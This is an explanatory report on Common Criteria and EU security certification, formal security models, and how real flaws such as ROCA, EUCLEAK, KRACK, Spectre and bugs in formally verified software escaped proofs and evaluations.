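| EAL6 | Security policy | Simple, layered design, with a complete mapping to the implementation | Stricter analysis of how well the tests cover the interfaces | High |
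| EAL7 | Also the interfaces and high-level design | As EAL6, with formal descriptions added | Tests also reach the implementation; the laboratory confirms all the developer's results | High |

ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the newest edition of this part of the standard, keeps all seven levels and mainly updates terminology and corrects mistakes.

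Under the Common Criteria, the required testing increases along with the required proof, and EAL7, the highest grade, requires the most of both. In aviation, by contrast, a developer who follows DO-333 does more proof in order to do less testing. A developer may add requirements to a Common Criteria grade, which the certificate marks with a plus sign, as in EAL4+, but cannot claim a grade with any of its parts removed. Even a developer who has proved everything must therefore still do the tests.

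### What the policy model proves

At EAL6 and EAL7, the developer must supply a formal security policy model (ADV_SPM in the standard). The model defines exactly what "secure" means for the product, and the developer proves that the modelled product can never leave a secure state.

Suppose a smart card holds a banking application and a transit application, and the policy is that an application may read only data it created. The card gives each application a number and marks each stored item with its creator's number. It lets an application read an item if the two numbers match. The invariant is then:

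whenever an application and an item have the same number, that application created the item.

The engineers prove that this is true of a new card and that every operation keeps it true. Storing an item is safe because the card copies the creator's number, but installing an application may not be. If the customer deletes banking application 3 but its PIN stays in memory, the card may give the number 3 to the next application, which could then read the PIN. The proof fails at this operation, and the engineers have to change the design, for instance by making deletion erase the data. A tester would have found the fault only by trying that sequence.

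EAL6 requires only this formal model. At EAL7 the developer must also describe the interfaces and high-level design formally, and prove that the descriptions agree. The proofs cover every sequence of operations in the model, but they apply to the real card only if it behaves as the model does.

### What the attack on the product tests

An attacker with a laser can violate that assumption. Suppose the transit application is number 2 (10 in binary) and the banking application is number 3 (11 in binary). A laser pulse that flips the last bit of the mark on the PIN turns the 3 into a 2, and the transit application can then read the PIN. As with the particle strike in the stopping-distance example, the proof is still correct but does not cover the change.

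The vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN, addresses whether such an attack works on the real chip. ENISA's *Cybersecurity Certification* (2020), a draft scheme from the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes it as assessing whether potential vulnerabilities could let attackers violate the security requirements. The laboratory looks for weaknesses in the design and in how people will use the product, then tries to exploit them.

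The vulnerability analysis has five levels. At level 1, evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses and try some attacks. At levels 2 to 5, the product must resist attackers of basic, enhanced-basic, moderate and high potential, respectively. Evaluators judge potential by the time an attack takes and the skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. A pass at level 5 means the evaluators found no attack within reach of someone with high potential, though one may still exist or a better method may appear later.

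The policy model therefore shows whether the rules would protect the data if the product followed them, and the vulnerability analysis is a search for ways to break the product as built. A certifier can require the analysis without the model. Spain's electronic passport, which Common Criteria's *Certified Products* (2024) lists at EAL4+, had to pass the vulnerability analysis at level 5 but needed no formal model. This is a reasonable choice for a device that an attacker can hold and take apart, but it is less reassuring for complicated access rules, because the laboratory's testers may not think of a dangerous sequence of operations.

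### Why the code needs no proof

Even at EAL7, the formal proofs end at the high-level design. The developer has to map the design to the source code, but Beckert and colleagues stress that nobody has to prove that the code implements the design. Tests provide some evidence that it does, though the standard does not require engineers to derive them from the formal model. Software engineers have criticised the process as "testing the paperwork". Rance DeLong and John Rushby argued in 2008 that the gap between the evaluated documents and the product widens as the grade rises.

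One argument for the rule is that many security policies can only be stated at a high level. "No application can read another's data" describes the whole card, and proving that one function returns the right number does not establish it. Requiring proof of the code would also have made EAL7 unattainable for most software when the standard appeared. The argument against the rule is that attackers exploit the program rather than the design. If the design limits a message to 256 bytes but the code does not check the length, the proof of the design succeeds even though the product is open to attack.

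The rule also helps to explain why a proof does not reduce the testing required, since a proof about the design cannot replace tests of code it does not cover. Beckert and colleagues thought a developer who did prove the code could replace functional testing altogether. Their view is hard to reconcile with a standard that includes independent tests in every grade, but a future edition could give credit for such a proof, as DO-333 does.

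For now, proof adds work to certification, though it is not always the largest part. Chetali and Nguyen applied all the formal methods of EAL7 to a Java Card virtual machine, the program that runs applications on many smart cards, but obtained only EAL4+. According to Beckert and colleagues, verification was only a fraction of the certification work, and full EAL7 would have required other laborious tasks, such as integration and penetration tests.

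### Three products at EAL7

The simplest EAL7 product, a data diode made by the Dutch company Fox Crypto, contains no software. It lets data pass from one network to another but not back. Inside, a photodiode turns incoming light into an electrical signal, a light source on the other side turns the signal back into light, and no circuit leads the other way. Ton (2023), in *Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10*, gives the policy in two sentences: all data may travel downstream, and none may travel upstream. At EAL7 a developer has to model such a policy formally and show that the high-level design obeys it, but Ton does not reproduce the proof.

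The evaluators spent ten days attacking the diode, checking among other things whether a signal could leak back through the power supply. Ton says they repeated a selection of the developer's tests, although EAL7 requires them to confirm all the results. This may be because the evaluation was a recertification that drew on earlier results. The report also warns that the diode depends critically on its surroundings and on secure delivery. If an employee connects the two networks with another cable, data can flow back even if the diode works perfectly.

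ProvenCore is a small operating system that keeps sensitive services separate from other software on a device. ANSSI (2019) certified version 1.0 at EAL7 after an evaluation by the laboratory Trusted Labs. The developer, ProvenRun, says its proof covers the generated code and the complete trusted computing base (all the software on which the system's security depends), which is much more than EAL7 requires. However, the company's announcement does not name the properties it proved, and its claim that the product leaves "almost no attack surface" does not follow from the proof alone, which assumes, for example, that the processor works correctly.

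Thales, which makes smart cards, also went beyond the requirement. It obtained EAL6 for a Java Card operating system in 2022 and later EAL7, with help from the French research institute CEA-List. CEA-List's *Towards the formal certification of security products* describes additions to Frama-C, the institute's analysis tool for C programs, that apply a general security property to every line of code. For example, if only one function may change a block of memory, the tool can require a proof that each write elsewhere in the program misses that block. On the Thales card this approach produced tens of thousands of small proofs. CEA-List does not list the properties, and it notes that manufacturers guard their security methods closely.

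The standard says EAL7 is practical only for products with "tightly focused security functionality", which fits the diode. The other two cases suggest that better tools have widened the range of suitable products. They also show that some developers will prove code when no certifier requires it, though these accounts come from a developer and from a partner that supplied the tools.

### How far a certificate travels

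A government that buys one of these products may not be able to rely on the grade. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, member countries recognise each other's certificates only up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 if the product follows a collaborative protection profile agreed by an international group of experts. Common Criteria tells members to treat any higher grade without such a profile as equivalent to EAL2.

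The Fox diode has a Dutch certificate at EAL7+ from 2023 and an earlier one from Singapore at EAL4+. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, both count as EAL2. Europe's SOG-IS agreement has recognised grades above EAL4, but only for certain kinds of product, including smart cards.

The limit on international recognition is defensible because a high grade depends on the skill of the laboratory's attackers, which a foreign government cannot easily judge. Governments may also prefer to check products for sensitive uses themselves. As a result, developers may have to repeat an evaluation in each market and get no international recognition for a formal model. The lack of recognition for formal models is odd because a finished proof, unlike a laboratory's ingenuity, can be rechecked by a computer anywhere. One obstacle is secrecy, because developers would have to share the design behind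 the proof. Foreign experts would also still have to judge whether the model was right.

### Grading by profile or by attacker

The United States has largely given up EALs. Its certification scheme, run by the National Security Agency, began moving away from them around 2009 and now evaluates commercial products against approved protection profiles, each with its own set of checks. Laboratories then examine similar products in the same way, so the results are easier to compare than grades based on targets that developers wrote themselves, and evaluations can also be faster.

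A fixed list of checks covers only the problems its writers thought of. The American profiles also use a rule called exact conformance, which, according to Common Criteria, bars an evaluation from going beyond the profile. A developer who has proved a product secure therefore cannot have the proof evaluated unless the profile requires one.

The European Union grades products by the attackers they can withstand. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) created the EUCC scheme to succeed the national schemes under SOG-IS. The scheme's assurance level is "substantial" for products that pass the vulnerability analysis at level 1 or 2, and "high" for those that pass at levels 3 to 5. Developers cannot assess their own products, and every evaluation must include a vulnerability assessment and independent functional tests. Certificates normally last no more than five years.

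This grading is useful to buyers, who usually care more about attackers than about design documents, but it gives developers little reason to prove anything. The product label shows the assurance level and the vulnerability analysis level, so a chip with a formal model can have the same label as one without. According to Eurosmart (2023), the association of Europe's digital security industry, the scheme also left recognition outside Europe unresolved. Eurosmart wanted member states to keep the existing arrangement until EUCC had an equivalent. The rules may change again, because the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) accompanies a proposal to replace the Cybersecurity Act, the law behind EUCC.

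### Formal models of selected functions

For EAL6 and EAL7, Common Criteria (2012) required a formal model of "select" security policies, so a developer could choose a narrow set. The 2022 edition extended the requirement to all of the product's security functions.

European certifiers soon allowed exceptions. In *ADV_SPM.1 interpretation for CC:2022 transition* (2024), a note from the Joint Interpretation Library, they explained that a complete model of a complex product takes a great deal of effort to develop, prove and evaluate. They let developers of chips and Java Cards model selected functions instead. These products account for almost all EAL6 and EAL7 certificates over the past 20 years. A chip's model must cover at least memory management and the loading of new code, if the chip has those functions, and a Java Card's must cover at least the firewall between applications. ENISA's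 *Formal methods* (2025) brought the exception into EUCC that December.

In March 2026 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published two new chip protection profiles that make this selective approach permanent. Eurosmart (2026), which issued the profiles, says one sets requirements for the whole chip and the other adds modules in which selected functions need a formal model. These functions are authentication of the chip to outside systems, secure loading, access control by memory address, and limits on the chip's built-in test features.

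The selected functions suit formal modelling because they consist of rules about who may do what and in which order. A developer can prove them thoroughly at a cost customers will pay, whereas a requirement to model everything might lead developers to seek only EAL5. Under the 2024 note, the certificate must also state one assurance level for the whole product and another for the modelled parts, so a careful buyer can tell them apart.

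Companies may choose the functions that are easiest to model over those most likely to fail. Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales, which sponsored the profile's development, all sell products in this market. The modules do not cover cryptographic services, where outside researchers found the ROCA and EUCLEAK vulnerabilities in Infineon's certified chips.

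## Infineon's certified chips: what the formal model left out

In September 2012 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, or BSI, certified the M7892 security chip at EAL6+. That level required the chip's maker, the German company Infineon, to supply a formal security policy model. It also required evaluators at the laboratory TÜV Informationstechnik to search for attacks within reach of someone with high attack potential. The plus sign stood for an added requirement, a procedure for handling reported flaws. sec-certs, a website that tracks security certificates, lists electronic passports among the products connected with the chip.

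Customers could order the M7892 with optional software libraries for encryption and digital signatures. Outside researchers found two serious flaws in these libraries, ROCA in 2017 and EUCLEAK in 2024. Both let an attacker work out secret keys the chip was supposed to protect.

### What Infineon had to model

Infineon's *Security Target Lite M7892 B11* (2020), the public security target for a later certificate of the same chip, lists the requirements that the formal model had to address. They cover which program may use which area of memory, errors in stored data, the flow of information within the chip, physical attacks, and the chip's behaviour after a fault.

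Infineon's formal model did not cover cryptography. The evaluators checked the security requirements for RSA, elliptic-curve signatures and random numbers, but Infineon did not have to prove anything about them. Until the 2022 edition, the Common Criteria allowed a formal model to cover only some of a product's security requirements. The 2012 model may have differed in detail from this description.

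Infineon also had to show that the model agreed with the description of the chip's interfaces, but EAL6 did not require a proof of this agreement.

### ROCA: primes with a pattern

To make a key pair for RSA, a common method of encryption and signing, a chip chooses two large prime numbers at random and keeps them secret. Their product becomes part of the public key. The method is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from the product.

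Version 1.02.013 of Infineon's library generated primes with a hidden structure. As a small example, suppose a library should choose from the 25 primes below 100 but uses only those that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 30. Only 31 and 61 qualify, so anyone who knows the rule can find the private key immediately. Their product, 1,891, also leaves a remainder of 1, so the rule leaves a trace in the public key. Real keys have hundreds of digits, and recovering a private key still took a lot of computing, but far less than if the primes had been properly random. The attacker needed only the public key, not physical access to the chip.

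An ordinary functional test would not reveal this. Since 31 and 61 really are prime, a message encrypted with their product decrypts correctly.

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) linked 16 smart-card certificates directly to the ROCA vulnerability and found another 119 that refer to those 16. A reference does not always mean that one product contains the other, so the products behind those 119 certificates still need to be checked. Infineon had also used the vulnerable library in security chips for laptops.

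Estonia's identity cards were among the affected products, but the government learned of the problem only in early September 2017, shortly before local elections in which people could use the cards to vote online. An Austrian e-health provider had sent an incident memo to all EU member states on 20 June. The memo named two vulnerable products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Following the references from those two products would not have led Estonia to its own card, which used a different certified chip with the same library.

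### EUCLEAK: an answer that took too long

The second flaw affected ECDSA, a digital signature method based on elliptic curves. For each signature, the chip chooses a new secret number and calculates its inverse. Multiplying a number by its inverse and dividing by a fixed modulus leaves a remainder of 1. If the modulus is 7, for example, 3 and 5 are inverses, because 3 × 5 = 15, and dividing 15 by 7 leaves a remainder of 1.

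The extended Euclidean algorithm, a standard way to find an inverse, works by repeated division. With a modulus of 7, it needs two divisions to invert 3 and three to invert 5. Someone who can time the calculation can therefore tell the two apart, even though both answers are correct. On a real chip, an attacker who learns the secret number used to make a signature can calculate the long-term signing key.

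Roche (2024) showed in *EUCLEAK* that the timing of Infineon's version depended on the secret number, even though Infineon had added a countermeasure to the step. Roche, who works for the French security company NinjaLab, recorded the chip's electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes. The calculations afterwards took about 24 hours, which Roche thought more engineering could cut to less than one.

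The attack worked on the YubiKey 5, a widely used security key for logging in to websites, if its firmware was older than version 5.7. Roche believed that every Infineon security chip running the library was vulnerable. Passports, cryptocurrency wallets and cars contain such chips, but Roche had not tested the attack on these products.

EUCLEAK is harder to exploit than ROCA because the attacker needs the device, expensive equipment and technical skill. Roche advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, since logging in without one exposes them to phishing, which is much more common.

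### How the proved rules could survive both attacks

The rules on memory access determine which program may read which data. In ROCA the attacker calculates the private key from public information, and in EUCLEAK the attacker measures the chip's electromagnetic emissions from outside. Neither attack requires a program to read memory it is not allowed to access, so an attacker can obtain the key even when the proved rules hold.

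It is less clear whether the formal model covered EUCLEAK, because information flow was on Infineon's list. BSI (2020) also describes the protection of keys against leakage during elliptic-curve calculations as part of the chip's security policy. But a proof can rule out only the flows that its model can represent. In a model with memory and data connections but no clock, a calculation with two divisions looks the same from outside as one with three. The lack of a clock is the most likely reason the proof did not rule out EUCLEAK, although Infineon's public security target does not describe the model in enough detail to confirm this. Alternatively, the model may have prohibited such leaks, but the argument connecting it to the real chip was wrong.

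Proof could have exposed both flaws if somebody had chosen the right properties to prove. An attempt to prove that the inversion takes equally long for every secret number would have failed, because 3 and 5, for example, take different times. For RSA, the right property would have been that the library could choose from nearly all primes of the required size.

Well-chosen tests could also have found both flaws. Generating a few thousand RSA keys and examining the remainders when their moduli are divided by small primes would have revealed the pattern, and timing the inversion for different numbers would have revealed the leak. As with the 737 MAX and the Hong Kong metro, what the engineers chose to check mattered more than whether they used proof or testing.

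### What eighty evaluations missed

The evaluators were well placed to find both flaws. According to Infineon, they had access to the source code and the low-level design. Roche had neither and had to reconstruct Infineon's algorithm from the emissions of a smart card with a similar chip.

Roche estimates that the EUCLEAK flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. If each evaluation had the same independent chance *p* of finding it, the chance that all 80 would miss it is (1 − *p*)^80, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3.7%. On that assumption, an evaluation that took months had less than a one in 25 chance of finding the flaw.

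But the evaluations were not independent. BSI's reports on the M7892 state that evaluators reused results from earlier rounds, and the same laboratory did the work each time. If the laboratories examined the inversion code afresh only five times, the same calculation allows each examination a chance of up to 45% of finding the flaw. The count of 80 is therefore weak evidence about the quality of any one evaluation, but much better evidence that repeated certificates should not be counted as repeated checks.

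The first of two possible defences in BSI's reports is that a certificate confirms a product's security only on the day of issue, because attack methods improve. BSI recommends reassessing a chip regularly, for example every year. This defence is partly fair for EUCLEAK, since Roche knew of no earlier attack on this form of the algorithm. But the library already included countermeasures against related attacks, so the evaluators knew what kind of leak to look for. The defence is weaker for ROCA, because the pattern was in the public keys all along.

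The second defence is that BSI, citing a German statute, stated in the 2012 report that its results included no rating of algorithms suitable for encryption, or of their implementation. RSA is such an algorithm, so a careful reader would have known not to treat the certificate as a judgement on its strength. The exclusion applies less naturally to EUCLEAK, because ECDSA is used only for signing. But few passport holders read certification reports, and a buyer could easily have assumed that a chip labelled EAL6 generated secure keys.

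Companies other than Infineon have also sold certified chips that leaked signing keys. Janovsky and colleagues describe three such cases, known as TPM-Fail, Minerva and Titan. In the Minerva case, researchers traced a smart card's leak to a certified library that offered two sets of elliptic-curve functions, a secure set and a fast set with no protection against such leaks. The card's developers had probably used the fast set by mistake, although the library's security target described the difference correctly.

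### New libraries beside the old ones

BSI continued to certify the M7892 after both discoveries. On 5 September 2017, eleven weeks after the Austrian memo, BSI (2017) renewed the certificate, which still covered the vulnerable RSA library. The evaluators had concentrated on a new library for other ciphers and on "adjustments regarding crypto security functionality". In penetration tests, they again found the chip resistant to attackers with high attack potential. Infineon had issued a new manual for the RSA library in June, so the adjustments may have been a response to ROCA.

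In January 2018 BSI approved a newer library, version 2.07.003, but customers could still order the old one (BSI, 2018). By 2020 the certificate covered RSA key generation only with the newer version. Customers with the old library had to generate their keys in another way or import them. Both options avoided ROCA, because the flaw affected how the library made keys, not how it used them.

The 2020 evaluation also repeated many of the penetration tests but still did not find EUCLEAK. The newer library again used Infineon's own method for generating RSA keys. It offered two functions for this, and BSI marked one "Not rated".

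Another certificate followed on 7 November 2024, two months after Roche published. According to sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*, it added library version 2.09.002 and kept both older versions, for which Infineon had written new manuals about a week before Roche's publication. Keeping an old library can make sense for customers who do not use the affected function or can protect it in their own software. But it means that a buyer cannot judge whether a product is safe from the chip's name and grade alone, and also has to know the library version and whether the card's developer followed the manual.

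Infineon's security target says that the company records every reported flaw in a database and checks whether it could affect future products. This helps after someone finds a flaw. The laboratory's technical reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot see how thoroughly the evaluators examined key generation or the timing of the inversion.

### Do stricter requirements go with fewer vulnerabilities?

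Two flaws in one company's libraries cannot show whether evaluation works in general. Janovsky and colleagues studied this question using the records of 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, 1,631 of them still active.

They compared these with the US National Vulnerability Database, where each entry lists the affected products by vendor, name and version. Their program counted a certificate as a match if the vendor was the same, the version numbers agreed and the product names were similar enough. Two of the researchers checked the results for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% of the matches were correct. The program linked 362 certificates to at least one vulnerability.

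The team then compared the strictness of individual requirements with the number and average severity of vulnerabilities published while a certificate was valid. The table shows the rank correlations. A value of −1 would mean that stricter requirements always went with fewer or milder vulnerabilities, and 0 would mean no such tendency. An asterisk marks negative correlations that were statistically significant at the 1% level.

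| Requirement | Number of vulnerabilities | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking of product versions and changes | −0.08* | −0.35* |
| Range of items tracked | −0.07* | −0.35* |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08* | −0.34* |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33* |
| Independent testing | −0.05* | −0.29* |
| Description of interfaces | −0.06* | −0.24* |
| Statement of security objectives | −0.07* | −0.14 |
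| Statement of security requirements | −0.07* | −0.12 |
| Handling of reported flaws | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Overall grade (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28* |

Stricter requirements were associated with slightly fewer and noticeably milder vulnerabilities. Janovsky and colleagues call the link with severity strong, though a correlation of −0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the ranks. The overall grade was not significantly correlated with the number of vulnerabilities.

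They also report finding no positive association, but they tested only for negative ones. Their figures imply that a test for a positive association between the requirement to handle reported flaws and the number of vulnerabilities would have passed the same 1% threshold. Companies that promise to deal with reports probably receive and publish more of them, so this result does not mean the procedure causes flaws. The plus sign on the M7892's grade stood for this flaw-handling requirement.

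The other correlations have similar problems. A simple product reaches a high grade more easily and has fewer places for a serious bug, so high grades could correlate with fewer serious bugs even if evaluation had no effect. Some vulnerabilities may lie in parts of a product that the evaluation never covered, and the database is incomplete.

The vulnerability database is especially incomplete for smart cards, whose makers rarely report flaws to it. The team found only two distinct smart card vulnerabilities, ROCA and Titan, and left smart cards out of the correlations. The nine requirements they tested did not include the formal security policy model. Their results therefore give some support to independent testing and vulnerability analysis for other products, but they are no evidence for or against formal models, or for the grades that chips like the M7892 receive.

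Better evidence would require more openness from the laboratories. Janovsky and colleagues note that vendors pay the laboratories, which gives the laboratories a reason to be lenient, and that the same laboratory usually reviews a product again later. They recommend automating at least some of the tests and publishing the results, preferably with tools that anyone can use, so outsiders can repeat the work.

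## Programs proved down to the code, and the bugs still found

Infineon's proofs covered a model of its chip's access rules, not the code of its libraries. Other developers have written proofs about the code itself, usually without a certifier asking for them, and outside researchers have then tried to break that code.

The table sorts 44 reported defects by cause. It lists a defect under "unproved code" if nobody had proved the code containing it, even if a proof elsewhere assumed that the code worked.

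| What developers had proved, at least in part | Unproved surrounding code | Wrong specification | False assumption | Faulty tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, a compiler | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems | 10 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs, cryptographic libraries | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| lean-zip, a compression program | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| seL4, an operating-system kernel | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
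| WPA2, the handshake that protects Wi-Fi | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These are not failure rates, because people searched some of these programs much harder than others.

### Code around the proof

CompCert translates C programs into machine code. Its developers, led by Xavier Leroy at the French research institute Inria, proved that if a C program has a defined meaning and CompCert produces a translation, the translation behaves as that meaning allows. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, puts the development at 42,000 lines, including about 6,000 for the compiler and 32,000 for the correctness proof.

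Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs with exactly one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong. This method works only if the compilers do not share mistakes. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs often failed on the same inputs, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result.

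In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at least once. CompCert had six such bugs, all in its unproved front end, which reads the C text. One test program checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but CompCert treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295, so the result was false. Partly because of these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover such conversions.

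Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found a similar pattern in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several servers. Their developers had proved the protocols that keep the copies consistent, but not the shim layer, the code that connects the protocols to the network and disk. Ten of the 16 bugs the researchers found were in this layer or in a library it used.

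Verdi, for example, saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between destroyed the data. Chapar's servers exchanged updates over UDP, a network protocol that may drop a packet or deliver it twice, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that the proved property holds if the network behaves as their model requires. UDP does not behave that way, and the fixes they suggested included not using it.

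The cryptographic library libcrux, made by the company Cryspen, mixes proved and unproved code. In November 2025 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same starting value on different computers. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) traces the fault to an unproved substitute routine for processors without special hashing instructions. Bhargavan, who had introduced the bug, replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). The machines used for testing never ran the substitute routine.

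Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software then looked for more defects. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 defects in libcrux and the related library hpke-rs, nine of them in unproved code. In hpke-rs, a 32-bit message counter could return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, and the library would then reuse old counter values to encrypt new messages. Cryspen (2026) published an advisory that listed several fixes and credited Kobeissi with first reporting two of the flaws. The company's *Security Policy* also commits it to publishing an advisory for every release with bug fixes from February 2026 onwards.

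Bhargavan also gives a longer record for HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Developers generated its 135,000 lines of C and assembly from proved source code, and another 1,800 lines of C support them. Over nine years, most of the bugs users found were in those 1,800 lines, which make up little more than 1% of the total. Bhargavan worked on the library, so this record is not independent.

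AI agents now write programs of this kind, and the gaps are in similar places. Ten agents built lean-zip and proved, among other things, that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte restores the original. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent attacked it with 105 million randomly altered inputs over about 19 hours. The attack exposed two defects:

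- The part that reads ZIP archives had no proofs. It believed a file that claimed to contain several exabytes of data, tried to reserve that much memory, and crashed.
- Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program needs in order to run, added 24 to the requested size without checking for overflow. A request for 2^64 − 1 bytes therefore reserved only 23 bytes, and the program could then write past the end of them.

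The second fault is an overflow like the one in the stopping-distance function, where the square of 256 became 0. Lean (2026) released a fix on 14 April that turns such an overflow into an error.

AI has also cut the cost of proving existing code. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that a system called CryptoProver took 11.4 hours and $467 to prove a library used by the messaging app Signal, once people had supplied the main contracts and a trusted library. For a second library, it proved the general code but not the faster versions written for particular processors. Certifiers would still need tests of those versions, since libcrux had gone wrong in its processor-specific code.

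### Specifications that were wrong or too narrow

Bhargavan said in a reply on 12 February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's proved code. The same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", presented three.

One concerned ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on a secret key that is meant to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM stores some numbers in compressed form, using *d* bits each. To restore a number *x*, a program must calculate 3,329*x*/2^*d* and round to the nearest whole number, which it can do by adding half the divisor before dividing and dropping the remainder:

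correct result = (3,329*x* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*

The formal specification added 1,664 instead, which is the right constant for compression. For *d* = 4 and *x* = 1, the correct result is 208, but the specification required 312. The running code returned 208, so no test of the program could have revealed the mistake.

A proof attempt would have revealed the first error, because the code and its specification disagreed. But Cryspen's build settings made the prover accept that part of the library without checking it, although the documentation listed it as proved. The second error, a missing step in the specification of encryption, survived for the same reason. So did the third, a false lemma that 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit, which the table counts as a false assumption because other proofs used it as one. *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues, 2024) had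 described proofs of the library that January, but the faulty specification dates from the following August. A certifier could guard against this by rerunning every proof on the version submitted for approval, with no checks switched off.

Correct specifications can also be too narrow, as they were for WPA2, the protocol that secures most Wi-Fi networks. A device and an access point exchange four messages to agree on a secret key. In 2005, researchers at Stanford proved that an attacker cannot learn the key or impersonate either side. Their proof concerned the protocol rather than any program. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published an attack called KRACK, which works as follows:

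1. The device receives the third message, installs the key, sets a packet counter to its starting value and sends the fourth message.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message, so the access point sends the third one again.
3. The device installs the same key a second time and resets the counter.
4. The device now encrypts new packets with counter values it has already used.

The cipher generates a string of bits *k* from the key and the counter, then combines it with the packet *p* using the XOR operation, giving *c* = *p* ⊕ *k*. If two packets share *k*, then *c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂, so an attacker who can guess the contents of one packet can work out the other. The restarted counter in hpke-rs could expose messages in the same way.

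The attacker never learns the key and cannot impersonate either side in the handshake, so both proved properties hold. Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that the proofs did not model when a device installs the key. The proofs omitted the requirement that a device never use the same key and counter value twice. Vanhoef noticed the problem while reading one implementation's code, when he wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice. A test that repeated the handshake's third message and checked the counter would also have exposed the problem.

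Fonseca and colleagues tested the specification itself by altering IronFleet's code at random and running the verifier on each altered version. Eventually the verifier passed a version that could carry out the same request twice, for instance adding to a counter twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known their specification did not rule this out and had not understood the proved property to include it. They added a comment to the code saying so. The original program did remove repeated requests, so the gap had harmed nobody, but a later programmer could have broken that feature without the proof failing.

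### Assumptions about memory and processors

seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what memory and devices every other program can use. Its developers proved that its 8,700 lines of C do only what an abstract specification allows. It follows, for example, that the kernel never writes past the end of a buffer. Donaldson gives the size of the whole proof development as about 200,000 lines. When the team added one feature, redoing the proofs took about a person-year.

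In 2009 the developers said they had assumed that the compiler, the kernel's assembly code, the start-up code, the handling of processor caches, and the hardware were correct. For some processors, they later removed the need to trust the compiler by proving that the machine code matches the C code. They also proved that programs can pass information to each other through stored data only where the security policy allows it.

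In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in widely used processors. Both involve speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before determining whether they should run. In one form of Spectre, a program checks that a position lies inside a table before reading from it. The processor predicts that the check will succeed and reads a secret byte from beyond the table, say 73. It then uses that byte to fetch cell 73 of a second table. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but cell 73 stays in the cache, its fast local memory. An attacker can then learn the secret byte by timing reads of the second table, because cell 73 loads fastest. Meltdown let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory in a similar way, because the processor fetched the data before enforcing the ban on reading it.

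*SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, describes Spectre as violating seL4's proved information-flow property. This goes too far, because the theorem covered only information that passes through stored data, and Spectre's attacker measures time. Even so, Spectre would have leaked secrets that a user wanted kept apart. seL4's model had no clock with which to represent the leak, and as far as outsiders can tell, neither did Infineon's. Ordinary tests would have missed the leak too, because every program still gives the right answers. Finding it required measuring timing on real processors.

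Memory limits caused a simpler failure in Verdi. One proved function called itself for each log entry that a slow server had missed. Each call used a little memory, and with more than 500,000 missing entries the program ran out and crashed. The function was correct for lists of any length only on a computer with unlimited memory.

### Errors in the proof tools

Three of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in IronFleet's verification tools. One of them made the tools approve any program, even one containing a plainly false statement. The prover crashed because its package contained incompatible libraries, but IronFleet's build program read the verifier's report only as far as the usual summary line and missed a later line reporting the crash. The bug was outside the part of the tool that handles proofs, and a simple test with a deliberately wrong program would have caught it.

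Errors in the reasoning part also occur, but more rarely. On 28 July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed a bug in its proof checker that let a malicious program get any statement accepted as a theorem. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but the person who found the Lean bug showed that an attacker could exploit it together with a different bug in nanoda. In September, *Trail of Bits' A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated another Lean bug, which made the checker accept a very short false proof of the theorem.

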